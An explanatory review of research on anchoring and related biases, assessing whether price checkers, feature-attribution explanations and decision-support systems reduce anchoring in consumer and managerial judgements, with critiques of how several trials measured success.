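# Using AI to reduce anchoring and other biases in consumer and managerial decisions

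## Anchoring, debiasing and how to tell whether a decision improved

Consumers and managers often base decisions on numerical estimates, such as what a used car is worth, what price a house should sell for, or how likely a project is to succeed. Psychologists have found that these estimates err in systematic ways. The best-documented error is anchoring, in which a number seen before a judgement, called the anchor, pulls the judgement towards it. An anchor may or may not carry useful information.

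Debiasing is any intervention meant to reduce a systematic error of judgement. Familiar examples are warnings and rewards for accuracy. Researchers have also tried software, including tools that check a price, chat assistants, and robo-advisers, which follow rules to recommend or carry out investments or loans. Many of these tools are decision support systems, which supply data, calculations or advice and leave the final decision to a person. This makes it hard to tell whether debiasing succeeded, because someone whose estimate changes after consulting the software may have judged better or may only have done what it suggested.

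### From a wheel of fortune to house prices

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65, even though the wheel plainly had nothing to do with the United Nations. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

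An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first few multiplications give a larger result in the descending sequence, and that group's median estimate was 2,250, compared with 512 for the other group. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain why planners often overestimate their chance of success. A new product succeeds only if every step in a series succeeds, and planners who start from the high odds of each step adjust too little for the number of steps. Seven independent steps with a 90 per cent chance each have a joint chance of about 48 per cent.

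In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had students and working estate agents tour a house and value it. Participants received identical information except for the listing price. Valuations rose with the listing price in both groups, so professional experience did not prevent anchoring. Agents who saw the highest price, $149,900, valued the house at $128,754 on average, according to the property site EdgeProp.

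Unlike a spin of a wheel, a listing price usually reflects an agent's advice and some knowledge of recent sales, so it is reasonable for a buyer to give it some weight. Northcraft and Neale showed that people valued the same house differently when only the listing price changed. A sensible remedy for anchoring in shops and offices has to reduce the influence of misleading numbers without teaching people to ignore informative ones.

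*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports the best-known purchase experiment on anchoring to an uninformative number. The researchers showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each item for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random device could turn either answer into a real sale. Students whose numbers fell in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for students in the bottom fifth.

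Yet more than 95 per cent of the same students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues concluded that people often know which of two things they prefer without knowing what either is worth to them. This makes it harder to judge purchases by their consistency, since a shopper can be consistent around an arbitrary starting price.

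### How strong the pull is when money changes hands

Anchoring affects many kinds of judgement. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, lists examples that include legal judgements, negotiation, and estimates of the mean temperature in Antarctica and the likelihood of nuclear war. The largest pooled estimate is in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) in *Management Science*. Across 2,601 effect sizes, the average is 0.825 standard deviations, which is large by the conventions of psychology and stays large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Effects varied widely, however, and were smaller, and sometimes absent, when the anchor was a random number or came from a different dimension from the quantity to estimate.

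*Anchoring in Economics* (2021), a meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Zacharias Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides, pools studies of what people will pay for goods or accept for them. The average effect is moderate, with a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the anchor and the price a person states, so the anchor accounts for about a tenth of the variation in stated prices. In the social security experiment, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 depending on the product, so the famous keyboard result is well above the average.

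Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, observed that classic estimation tasks replicate well, while studies of preferences and willingness to pay had given inconsistent results. *Anchoring in Payment* reports sixteen field studies with 21,997 people under "pay what you want" pricing, where customers choose their own price, and found anchoring both with and without real money. Anchoring therefore does affect purchases, but a designer who expects every shopper to behave like the keyboard buyers will overestimate how much bias there is to correct.

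Familiarity seems to matter too. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, gave students at Tsinghua University high and low anchors for a range of quantities, including the prices of everyday products. The anchors significantly moved every estimate except the price of toilet paper, which averaged 24 and 28 under the two anchors. One item is weak evidence, but the likely explanation is that people who buy something regularly already have a price in mind.

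A trial among scientists found no evidence of anchoring. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) wanted to know why reviewers of academic papers so rarely raise their scores after authors answer their criticisms. They had 108 researchers in computer science and related fields review a fake paper. The control group saw an animated chart with a strong result. The experimental group saw the chart frozen on a frame with a much weaker result and scored the paper. They were then told that a technical fault had stopped the animation and allowed to revise their scores. Liu and colleagues blamed a fault because reviewers might otherwise have marked the paper down for its authors' carelessness, which is different from anchoring.

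The frozen chart lowered the first scores. If one picks a reviewer at random from each group, the control reviewer gave the higher score for the paper's evaluation 64 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. After the correction that figure was 49 per cent, and for the overall score it was 50 per cent, the level expected by chance. Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring, but a sample of 108 cannot exclude a small effect, and the correction was clearer than most replies to reviewers. The trial still gives some reason to doubt that a first number always sticks, though these reviewers were experts with a plain reason to discard their first impression.

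### Two explanations and the cures they suggest

Psychologists disagree about why anchors work. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was insufficient adjustment: people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Suppose a buyer would believe any price between 7,000 and 9,000 euros for a certain car. The buyer would settle near 7,000 after starting from 6,000, but near 9,000 after starting from 10,000. If this explanation is right, more time, fewer distractions or a reward for accuracy should help by keeping people adjusting for longer. A price checker should also help by giving them a better starting number.

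The rival account is selective accessibility, which Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler developed in the 1990s. It holds that the bias starts when people compare the item with the anchor. A buyer who considers whether a car is worth 10,000 euros treats that figure as a hypothesis and looks for reasons it might be true, so the low mileage and new tyres come to mind but the rust does not. The buyer then bases the later estimate on a lopsided set of facts. Thinking harder about the same facts will not help much, but bringing the neglected evidence to mind should, for instance by asking the buyer why the price might be too high. A reflective assistant, meaning a chat assistant instructed to ask questions and prompt thought instead of giving an answer, fits this account better than a price checker does.

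Neither account has fully held up in tests. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues expressed the adjustment account as a formal model, which predicts that people with less time will give answers closer to the anchor. They could not confirm this prediction across four studies with 898 participants, and they proposed discarding the current version of the model, although they still think some other adjustment model is the most promising approach.

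*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,968 people gave estimates under varied conditions. Here, by contrast, the overall pattern fitted adjustment, and an account based on noisy judgement, better than selective accessibility. Yu and colleagues recorded eye movements and argued that both adjustment and selective accessibility operate. People with an anchor searched the screen faster, as selective accessibility would predict, and their pupils widened as the anchor moved further from the truth, a sign of effort that fits adjustment. Both signs are indirect, and the pupil result comes from an experiment with 31 students.

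The evidence on what reduces anchoring is a little firmer than the evidence on what causes it. Both *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and the metastudy found smaller effects where researchers had used a debiasing intervention. However, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates rewards with weaker anchoring, while the metastudy found that rewards did little or nothing. The metastudy deserves more trust on this point because it varied the rewards itself, whereas a comparison across published studies also reflects the other differences between them.

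Warnings seem to do little to reduce anchoring. Röseler (2024) reported three replications with 657 participants in which neither a forewarning nor cognitive load (a second task that occupies the mind) changed the size of the effect. The metastudy did find that load made anchoring worse, so the effect of load remains an open question. People in the metastudy who felt they knew more about the subject were less prone to anchoring. This agrees with the toilet paper result and is the best reason to hope that software with good price data could help.

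### Other errors that the software targets

Anchoring is one of several biases that affect decisions. The sunk cost fallacy is continuing with something because of money, time or effort that cannot be recovered. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known at the time. The decoy effect is a shift in choices towards one option after a seller adds another that is plainly worse than it. Confirmation bias is seeking out, or giving extra weight to, evidence for what one already believes. Overconfidence is being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. Tversky and Kahneman reported that people who named ranges that should have missed the true value 2 per cent of the time missed it about 30 per cent of the time.

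### Three measures

To tell whether an intervention worked, a researcher needs separate measures of the bias, the quality of the judgement, and how far the person followed the advice.

The anchoring index supplies the number for the bias. It compares a group that saw a high anchor with a group that saw a low one:

anchoring index = (average estimate after the high anchor − average estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

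An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel of fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36, using medians instead of averages. Ariely and colleagues also mentioned either 10 or 50 cents to people, then asked how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. On average, people asked for 39.82 and 59.60 cents respectively, which makes the index 0.49. In *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later study, the index for estate agents was 0.67.

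Error against the truth measures quality:

error = average of |estimate − true value|

The vertical bars make a miss count the same whether the guess was too high or too low. Without them, a guess that was 1,000 too high would cancel one that was 1,000 too low, and a group of poor judges could appear to have no error.

Weight of advice measures reliance, which is how far a person's final decision follows the system's advice. It comes from experiments in which a participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final answer. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research and its extension from human advisers to software.

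weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 7,000, hears 8,000 and settles on 7,750 gives the advice a weight of 0.75. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and copying it gives 1. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Neither a high nor a low weight is good in itself. Baines and colleagues found that people tend to penalize an AI adviser more than a human one for past mistakes, so they may give a system less weight than it deserves.

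An invented example shows why all three measures are needed. A car is worth 8,000 euros. Half of the buyers first see an anchor of 6,000 and the other half see 10,000. Without help, the first half estimate 7,000 and the second half 9,000. They then consult a system that gives everyone the same valuation.

| What the buyers do | Estimate after 6,000 | Estimate after 10,000 | Anchoring index | Error | Weight of advice |
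|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 7,000 | 9,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | none |
| Copy a system that says 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy a system that says 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 1 |
| Move halfway to 8,000 | 7,500 | 8,500 | 0.25 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Move halfway to 11,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 1,500 | 0.5 |

Copying the advised valuation removes the anchoring whether or not the advice is correct, but the error disappears with correct advice and triples with wrong advice. Moving halfway toward the advised valuation halves the anchoring index in either case, while the error falls to 500 with good advice and rises to 1,500 with bad.

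This property of the index does not depend on the figures chosen. If the weight of advice, *w*, is the same for everyone, each final estimate is (1 − *w*) times the first estimate plus *w* times the advice. Both groups received the same advice, so it cancels out when the low group's average is subtracted from the high group's, leaving (1 − *w*) times the original gap. The index therefore falls in exact proportion to how much people defer, however accurate the advice is. People also see the system's figure before making their final judgement, and experiments have found that AI advice can act as an anchor.

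A smaller anchoring gap does not by itself show that a decision improved. The same is true of reductions in other biases. If managers follow a program's recommendation to abandon every struggling project, the sunk cost fallacy will no longer appear in the data, but they will have abandoned some projects that were worth finishing.

Measuring error can show whether a decision improved only when there is a true value to compare it with. A car has a market price, and a forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome, but nobody can look up what a bottle of wine is worth to a particular drinker. When there is no true value, researchers can check whether people choose a dominated option, one that is worse than another available option whatever happens, though this catches only the clearest mistakes.

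Even a fall in error can mislead if the system was always right, because buyers who copied its advice blindly would get the same results as buyers who weighed it carefully. To distinguish them, an experiment needs trials in which the advice is wrong and participants have the means to notice. Participants who follow good advice and depart from bad advice show appropriate reliance, while those who accept advice despite available evidence that it is wrong show automation bias.

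## Design proposals and the first decision-support trials

After seeing an anchor, a person considers whether the number could be right, recalls relevant facts, and adjusts from the number to reach their own estimate. Researchers have designed software to intervene at each of these steps. The step they choose affects how well the software should work and how much of the judgement stays with the person.

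The most direct approach is to give people the answer. A price checker for used cars does this by estimating a car's value, so even a buyer who adjusts too little from that estimate should end up close to the car's true value. However, the buyer doesn't have to think about the car at all, and a wrong estimate can become a new anchor.

A system can also judge the anchor, for example by flagging an asking price as unfair. This should act earlier, by discouraging the buyer from treating the price as a serious possibility. General warnings about anchoring had no effect in Röseler's replications, but a flag on a particular price is more informative because it shows the buyer which way to adjust.

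Another option is to explain which features matter, usually through feature attribution, which shows how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. If the car buyer overlooks the rust, a list that includes its 900-euro reduction in the predicted value is a reminder. This addresses recall, the step where the bias arises according to the selective accessibility account.

Asking buyers to consider the opposite addresses the same step, but they have to supply the missing facts themselves, for instance by naming two reasons why the price might be too high. Because the prompt contains no valuation, it cannot mislead them about the car's value, but it is of little use to buyers who know nothing about cars.

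Designers can also change the order and layout of information. A valuation program might show recent sales before the asking price, or put them in a table. *Reducing Property Appraisal Bias with Decision Support Systems* (Evans, Lausberg and Sui Sang How, 2019) cites an experiment on commercial property in which a tabulated display reduced bias, though by an uncertain amount. Some systems ask for the person's own estimate before showing advice, which makes the advice less likely to act as an anchor.

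### The case for explanations

The hope that feature attributions would reduce anchoring comes largely from medicine. *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reviewed work in psychology and philosophy on how people reason, then matched types of explanation to the reasoning errors they might correct. It started from errors common in intensive care and the remedies doctors already taught. For example, a doctor who overestimates a rare disease after seeing a memorable case should see how common the disease is. A doctor who looks only for confirming evidence should see the patient's findings before any suggested diagnosis.

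To reduce anchoring in doctors who settle on a diagnosis too early, Wang and colleagues proposed showing the attributions for several possible diagnoses together, so that the doctor notices when a finding such as low blood pressure fits more than one of them. They also borrowed the premortem, an exercise in which people assume their judgement was wrong and work out why. Software can support this exercise by stating which inputs would have to differ for the prediction to change, or by varying the inputs slightly to see whether the diagnosis holds.

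Wang and colleagues built a diagnostic tool along these lines, trained it on real intensive care records, and watched 14 mostly junior clinicians use it on one or two cases each. Most did not want to see the predicted diagnosis until they had formed their own. After the system was accurate on his first case, one clinician began his second by looking at the predictions and reached wrong diagnoses.

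These sessions helped the designers understand what clinicians wanted, but they could not show that explanations reduce anchoring, because there was no comparison group and nobody measured bias. The proposal also changes when applied to prices. A doctor can compare the evidence for rival diagnoses, but a price prediction usually comes with one list of attributions, which explains only why that price is right. According to selective accessibility, such one-sided evidence causes anchoring. Researchers later tested the idea on price estimates.

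Other work suggests that explanations can themselves create anchors. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people thought aloud while using two kinds of explanation. Participants showed anchoring when they used graphs of feature contributions, but not when they used similar examples. The review also cites a study in which showing a model's confidence led people with little knowledge of the subject to endorse its predictions.

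The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses also affects how they use it. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, found that users who saw a model's weaknesses early made fewer errors because they relied more on their own judgment, but also underestimated what the model could do.

### Calculation without advice: marketing simulations

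Researchers tested decision support systems for decades before explanations became popular. Many of these systems made no recommendations and only helped managers calculate.

*Effectiviteit van marketing management support systemen* (van Bruggen, Smidts and Wierenga, 1994) describes an experiment with 80 marketing managers and 160 students. Each participant ran one firm's brands in MARKSTRAT, a simulation in which five firms each sell two brands of a product similar to a video recorder. Over four rounds, participants set prices, advertising, production and sales force size, trying to win as much of the market as possible.

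Some participants had a system that predicted the results of a plan before they committed to it. One version's predictions were wrong by 3 per cent on average, and another's by 23 per cent. Other participants had a program that analysed what had happened in the market and suggested possible causes. A control group had no system.

Both forecasting systems raised market share, and the more accurate one raised it more in every round. The diagnostic program produced a significant gain only in the first round, when the market was still unfamiliar. All the systems made participants take longer to decide, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

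The participants' opinions did not match these results. They rated the accurate and inaccurate forecasting systems as equally useful, and neither system changed their confidence in their decisions much. The diagnostic program tended to raise confidence the most, although it helped market share the least.

Managers who make the same decision repeatedly can anchor on their last choice and leave a budget almost unchanged although the market has moved. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of a Marketing Decision Support System* (1998), the same three researchers reported that people who used such a system were less prone to this, varied their decisions more, and performed better. Users with weaker analytical skills and those under little time pressure gained most.

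This is the most convincing of the early successes, because better performance shows that users were not merely changing their plans more often. Users of the forecasting systems also had to devise each plan themselves, so they could not simply accept a recommendation. Still, the 1994 results suggest that they did not know how far to trust the forecasts. Their market share depended on the accuracy of the software, but they could not tell a good forecasting system from a much worse one.

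More data does not always help either. *A Psychological Approach to Decision Support Systems* (Hoch and Schkade, 1996) found that forecasters often search their experience for a similar situation. A system that supplies past cases makes this search easier, but according to Evans and colleagues, it made forecasts less reliable in an unpredictable setting. Forecasts improved when Hoch and Schkade combined the past cases with statistical support. The outcome of one similar case is a poor guide in an unpredictable market, and a database may only give forecasters more anchors to choose from.

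### Property valuation

George, Duffy and Ahuja (2000), in *Countering the anchoring and adjustment bias with decision support systems*, adapted Northcraft and Neale's listing-price experiment to test software with property valuers. They expected their house-appraisal program, which included warning messages, to reduce the influence of the listing price. It did not, and they suspected that the program's design was at fault.

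Later trials were more encouraging. Owen Tidwell, whose dissertation was *An Investigation into Appraisal Bias* (2011), worked with Paul Gallimore on an experiment in which participants valued vacant industrial land after seeing an anonymous expert's earlier opinion. Some could use CoStar, a commercial database of property sales with analytical tools. Access appeared to weaken the earlier opinion's influence and encouraged participants to consult more comparable sales. Valuers in unfamiliar markets do not usually search more widely on their own, so the database may have helped by making the search easier.

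Carsten Lausberg and Anja Dust tried three versions of a spreadsheet with German valuers and novices, using the building's book value as the anchor. One version only performed the calculation. Another added a warning about anchoring and a slider for changing the final value. The full version also guided users through each step and helped them compare sources. It produced more accurate valuations with less spread, and users took longer over them. The results for the warning version were less convincing, and Lausberg and Dust thought its message might have been unclear.

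Evans and colleagues repeated the German experiment in South Africa and reported it in enough detail to assess. They sent professional valuers and students an information pack about a fictitious office building in Cape Town, with a deliberately low asking price of 11 million rand. Of the 88 participants who gave usable answers, 47 used a plain spreadsheet and 41 used a version with guidance, charts, plausibility checks and a final warning about anchoring. Only about 3 per cent of the 1,345 professionals invited took part, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

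| | Plain spreadsheet | With decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47 | 41 |
| Average valuation (million rand) | 13.91 | 13.37 |
| Lowest and highest valuation (million rand) | 9.82 to 21.57 | 9.41 to 18.90 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 15.6% | 14.8% |

The valuations varied slightly less with support, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.885). The average valuation was also closer to the low asking price with support, whereas a successful remedy should move it further away. Students, who might be expected to need the most help, gave an average valuation of 12.40 million rand with support and 13.41 million without it.

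The final warning did not work as intended. Of the 41 people who saw it, 16 changed their valuation, and nine of those 16 moved it down, towards the anchor. Evans and colleagues reported that the average rose by 1.37 per cent after the warning, but this figure leaves out those nine people. Across all 41, the average fell by 0.38 per cent.

The experiment could not have measured anchoring directly. Everyone saw the same low price, so there was no high-price group with which to calculate an anchoring index, and the building was fictitious, so it had no true value against which to check the answers. Agreement between valuers is a poor substitute, because if all 88 people had copied the asking price, the spread would have been zero and the bias complete. Dust, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the property appraisal bias with decision support systems*, had earlier presented the German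 and South African experiments as showing that software can reduce anchoring, but the South African results do not justify that confidence.

A laboratory experiment on business intelligence software, which organises company data for managers, suggests one reason for such mixed results. Participants used the software to make a forecast, and the researchers presented the same number both as a spurious anchor and as a plausible one. The software weakened the effect of the spurious anchor but not of the plausible one. Company data can show that a number has nothing to do with the forecast, but a plausible anchor, such as an asking price, book value or expert opinion, is much harder to dismiss.

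### Debiasing without AI

Any benefit from software has to be weighed against simpler methods. Wong (2024), in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, tested two that need no software. In a preliminary experiment, 104 people with experience of evaluating suppliers rated a company on cost, quality, service and delivery. Everyone read the same description of its recent performance and saw the same scores from the previous year, except that its cost score was 9 out of 9 for some participants and 1 out of 9 for others.

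Participants rated the current cost at 7.08 on average after seeing the high score and 3.39 after the low one, an anchoring index of 0.46. The old cost score also affected the other ratings, even though participants had read that the four dimensions were independent. Those who saw the high score put the chance of using the supplier again at 71 per cent on average, compared with 59 per cent for those who saw the low one.

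Wong proposed that an extreme score changes how people read the rating scale itself. After someone sees a 1, a 5 looks generous. This differs from both main accounts of anchoring because the person's opinion of the supplier may stay the same while their rating changes.

The main experiment, with 406 people, used milder past scores of 8 and 2 as anchors. Some participants had to consider the opposite by giving two reasons why the old cost score was too high or too low. Others did an exercise called mental mapping before they saw the score. They imagined the best possible supplier, who would deserve a 9, and the worst, who would deserve a 1, so that both ends of the scale had a meaning.

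The anchoring index for cost was 0.27 without either technique and about 0.2 with each of them. Considering the opposite lowered the cost rating after a high score from 6.21 to 5.75 but had no significant effect after a low one. Mental mapping raised the rating after a low score from 4.57 to 5.04 but did nothing after a high one. It also raised the stated chance of using the low-scored supplier again from 60 to 72 per cent, close to the 74 per cent for the high-scored supplier without any intervention.

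Wong recommended that managers consider the opposite when past performance was very good and use mental mapping when it was very poor. The evidence for choosing between the techniques this way is weak. Their effect did not differ significantly between high and low anchors on any of the four ratings, although it did for the chance of using the supplier again. Several of the reported differences are also significant only under a one-sided test, which looks only for effects in the predicted direction. The experiment found smaller gaps between the groups, but it did not show that anyone judged more accurately, because nobody knew which rating the supplier deserved.

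Considering the opposite has a longer record than mental mapping. Wong cites earlier studies that found it effective for car valuations and employee appraisals. But Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) caution in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing* that it can backfire, because listing too much counterevidence can itself bias the decision. They also describe a simpler technique, in which people assume their first estimate is wrong, make another, and average the two. This helps when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. A strong anchor is likely to pull both in the same direction, so averaging may do little to reduce its effect.

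Training people to recognise biases has been disappointing. Aczel and colleagues divided 154 Hungarian students into a group that learned to recognise ten biases by comparing examples, a group that only learned about the biases, and a group with no training. The training sessions lasted three hours. Four weeks later, the students who had compared examples did better only on tasks involving statistical principles, which did not include anchoring.

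Nudges, which change how information appears without removing options or changing prices, are another cheap alternative. Online shops already use similar techniques to sell more, such as showing a crossed-out higher price as an anchor. In *Using Digital Nudges on Analytics Dashboards to Reduce Anchoring Bias*, Oz, Tran-Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested whether nudges could reduce anchoring on a software system's default forecast. Their 61 participants started from that forecast and decided how many products to send to each region in a simulated company. Beforehand, some read a message that appealed to what other people do, and some read one that explained how to approach the problem.

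The explanatory message helped only participants who did well on a quiz about economics and supply chains, and only in the second round. Oz and colleagues found this in an analysis they added after their main tests, so it needs confirmation. Their measure was also weak. They treated any movement away from the default forecast as a reduction in anchoring, so a participant who overrode a good forecast would have counted as less biased than one who sensibly accepted it.

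### Why the trials disagree

The results conflict partly because the programs did different things. Warnings did badly in the property trials, whether they appeared during the valuation or at the end. A warning can alert people to a possible error, but it does not give them a better estimate, and some of the South African participants moved theirs in the wrong direction. The marketing simulations showed users the likely result of a plan, and the CoStar database gave them the prices of similar properties. In South Africa, however, a supported spreadsheet with both guidance and market data was not enough. With only 88 participants, that trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

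The source of the anchor probably also mattered. Evans and colleagues discuss the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, who distinguished numbers that people generate themselves from numbers that others give them. People who start from their own number know that it needs adjusting, and more effort can help them adjust further. A manager starting from last round's budget is doing this, and a simulation can show how outdated that budget is. A valuer who has read an asking price may not realise that it has influenced the valuation. This distinction fits the contrast between the marketing results and those of George and colleagues. It fits less well with the CoStar experiment, where the anchor was someone else's opinion and the database still seemed to help.

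Researchers in the marketing experiments treated more variation from round to round as a sign of weaker anchoring, while those in the South African valuation trial hoped for less variation between people. Neither measure is an anchoring index, and only the marketing experiments could also check decisions against an outcome, the market share produced by the simulation. That check matters most when the anchor is plausible, because a person who still gives it some weight after consulting the software may be judging correctly.

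## Online experiments with explained predictions and price checks

Evans and colleagues could not measure anchoring or accuracy in their South African trial. An online experiment can solve part of this problem by showing hundreds of people real goods, hiding the price from some and giving software to others. In *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023) did this with used cars to test a 2019 suggestion by Wang and colleagues that feature attributions might counter anchoring.

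### Six used cars and two anchors

The 390 German participants each estimated the market price of six cars from real listings on the site Autoscout24. A machine learning model, trained on 34,232 listings from 2021, supplied a fair price for each car. Haag and colleagues dropped 19 people who valued a car at less than 500 euros, which left 371.

| Car | Listing price (euros) | Model's fair price (euros) | Listing price above fair price | Traffic light |
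|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opel Corsa | 7,500 | 5,193 | 44% | red |
| Opel Corsa | 5,990 | 5,220 | 15% | yellow |
| Opel Corsa | 8,480 | 8,256 | 3% | green |
| Audi A6 | 22,690 | 16,652 | 36% | red |
| Audi A6 | 28,900 | 25,502 | 13% | yellow |
| Audi A6 | 24,999 | 22,981 | 9% | green |

The price check was a traffic light that turned green when the listing price was within 10 per cent of the model's price, yellow when it was up to 20 per cent away and red beyond that. It did not show a price of its own.

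The other form of support was a plot of feature attributions, made with a widely used method called SHAP. SHAP starts from the average predicted price for that type of car and works out how much each feature moves the prediction, averaging over the different orders in which the features could come into play. The contributions always add up:

predicted price = average predicted price + sum of the features' contributions

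Suppose the average small car is worth 8,000 euros. If high mileage contributes −1,500, age −900 and an automatic gearbox +400, the prediction is 6,000. A reader who sees all these amounts can work out the model's price, so an explanation with numbers also works as a price check. The plots in this experiment did not give the contributions in euros.

The two anchors were the listing price and an advertisement beneath the car for garages priced at 60,000 euros. A loading symbol replaced the car's details for the first three seconds so that people saw the advertisement first.

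Haag and colleagues ran two experiments because seeing a listing price for one car could have influenced estimates of the next. In the first, 260 people saw the listing price for every car and the advertisement for half of the cars. They had no support, the traffic light, the plot, or both. In the second, 130 people never saw a listing price, but again saw the advertisement for half of the cars. They had either no support or the plot, since the traffic light can't be used without a listing price.

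Both anchors raised estimates. People who saw the listing price estimated 10,925 euros on average, 16 per cent more than the 9,419 euros from people who saw neither anchor. The standardised effect is small (d = 0.197), partly because the estimates cover both a cheap Corsa and an expensive Audi and so vary widely. The advertisement alone raised the average to 10,419 euros (d = 0.125), an effect that was barely significant in a one-sided test. It had no detectable effect on people who could also see the listing price, which suggests that people stop relying on an irrelevant number once they have a relevant one.

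Haag and colleagues recruited participants for the two experiments from different online panels, so they were not randomly assigned to see a listing price. Some of the 1,506-euro gap may therefore reflect differences between the panels rather than the effect of the listing price.

It is also odd to call this effect a bias. The model's prices for the six cars average 13,967 euros, so both groups guessed too low, and the people who saw the listing price came closer. The baseline error in Haag and colleagues' analysis was 2,833 euros with listing prices and 4,420 without them. All six sellers asked more than the model's price, but people could still learn something from the listing prices about what an Audi A6 costs.

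Explanations did not reduce the effect of either anchor. People who had the plot stayed about as close to the listing price as people without it, and they responded similarly to the advertisement (p = 0.851). When a listing price was shown, no form of support significantly reduced estimation error. The traffic light lowered the error by 325 euros, the plot by 345 and the combination by 475, each with a standard error of about 350 to 365 euros. The plot did a little better in the second experiment, lowering the error by 664 euros (p = 0.059). It included a reference line at the average predicted price for that class of car, which may have helped people who had no other price to compare with.

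### What the traffic light changed

Despite this, Haag and colleagues concluded that the traffic light, alone or with the plot, helps reduce anchoring. Their evidence is the distance between each person's estimate and the listing price. The table below combines their regression results for each colour. The first row gives the unaided group's distance from the listing price in euros, and the other rows show how much each form of support changed it. A minus sign means people's estimates were closer to the listing price.

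| | Green cars | Yellow cars | Red cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 5,465 | 6,589 | 5,325 |
| Traffic light | −1,917 | −1,510 | +459 |
| Plot | −714 | −318 | −1,011 |
| Traffic light and plot | −2,659 | −1,467 | +114 |

For fairly priced cars, the green light moved estimates 1,917 euros closer to the listing price, which is the sensible reaction to learning that a price is fair.

Haag and colleagues base their claim about mitigation on the unfairly priced cars, where they report a significant effect of +2,376 euros. This number is an interaction, the difference between the light's effect on red cars and its effect on green cars, and it shows that people noticed the colours and responded to them. Testing whether a red light weakened the anchor requires comparing people who saw the red light with unaided people looking at the same cars. That difference is −1,917 + 2,376, or about 459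 euros. With the plot added, it is −2,659 + 2,773, or about 114 euros.

Haag and colleagues did not test these net figures, but their published standard errors allow a rough test. Everyone valued two cars of each colour, so the light's effect on red cars has the same standard error as its effect on green ones, 826 euros. The 95 per cent interval around the estimate of 459 euros therefore runs from about −1,160 to +2,080 euros, so the effect could be helpful, harmful or zero. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the regression treats 1,488 estimates as independent when they came from 248 people.

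The first row of the table suggests why the red light had so little effect. Unaided people valued the red cars at about 5,300 euros below the listing price, and the model's fair price was only 4,173 euros below it on average, so they were already sceptical enough. They were just as sceptical about the green cars, which they valued at almost 5,500 euros below the listing price when the model's gap was 1,121 euros. This fits a point Haag and colleagues mention, that people may assume all asking prices on used-car sites are too high. Unaided participants seem to have knocked a similar amount off every price, and the traffic light helped them tell which cars were overpriced. That is useful to a car buyer, but it mostly worked by making people trust fair prices more.

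### A true price that came from the adviser

Another problem with the error figures is that Haag and colleagues used the prediction of the model that drove the traffic light as each car's true price. A participant who followed the light would tend to score as more accurate whether or not the model was right, so the figures partly measure reliance on the model.

The model was fairly accurate, with an average error of 1,200 euros, or 10 per cent, on listings held back from training. The band for a green light is also 10 per cent wide, so an ordinary model error could turn a green light yellow. The model was trained on advertised prices, which may differ from what buyers finally pay.

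The experiment also can't provide an anchoring index, because each car had only one listing price. A stronger version would list one Corsa at 5,000 euros for half the participants and 7,500 for the rest, compare their estimates with an independent valuation, and sometimes show the wrong colour. The experiment gives decent evidence that people pay attention to a price check and that a plot without euro amounts does little to reduce the influence of a listing price. It gives no good evidence that either one helped people judge a car's value more accurately.

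### Do explanations add anything to a prediction?

Haag and colleagues expected explanations to help partly because a meta-analysis had found that people with explained AI support did better than people without it. But that gain might come entirely from the AI's predictions. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which explained support improved people's performance, but adding explanations to an AI's output made no significant difference.

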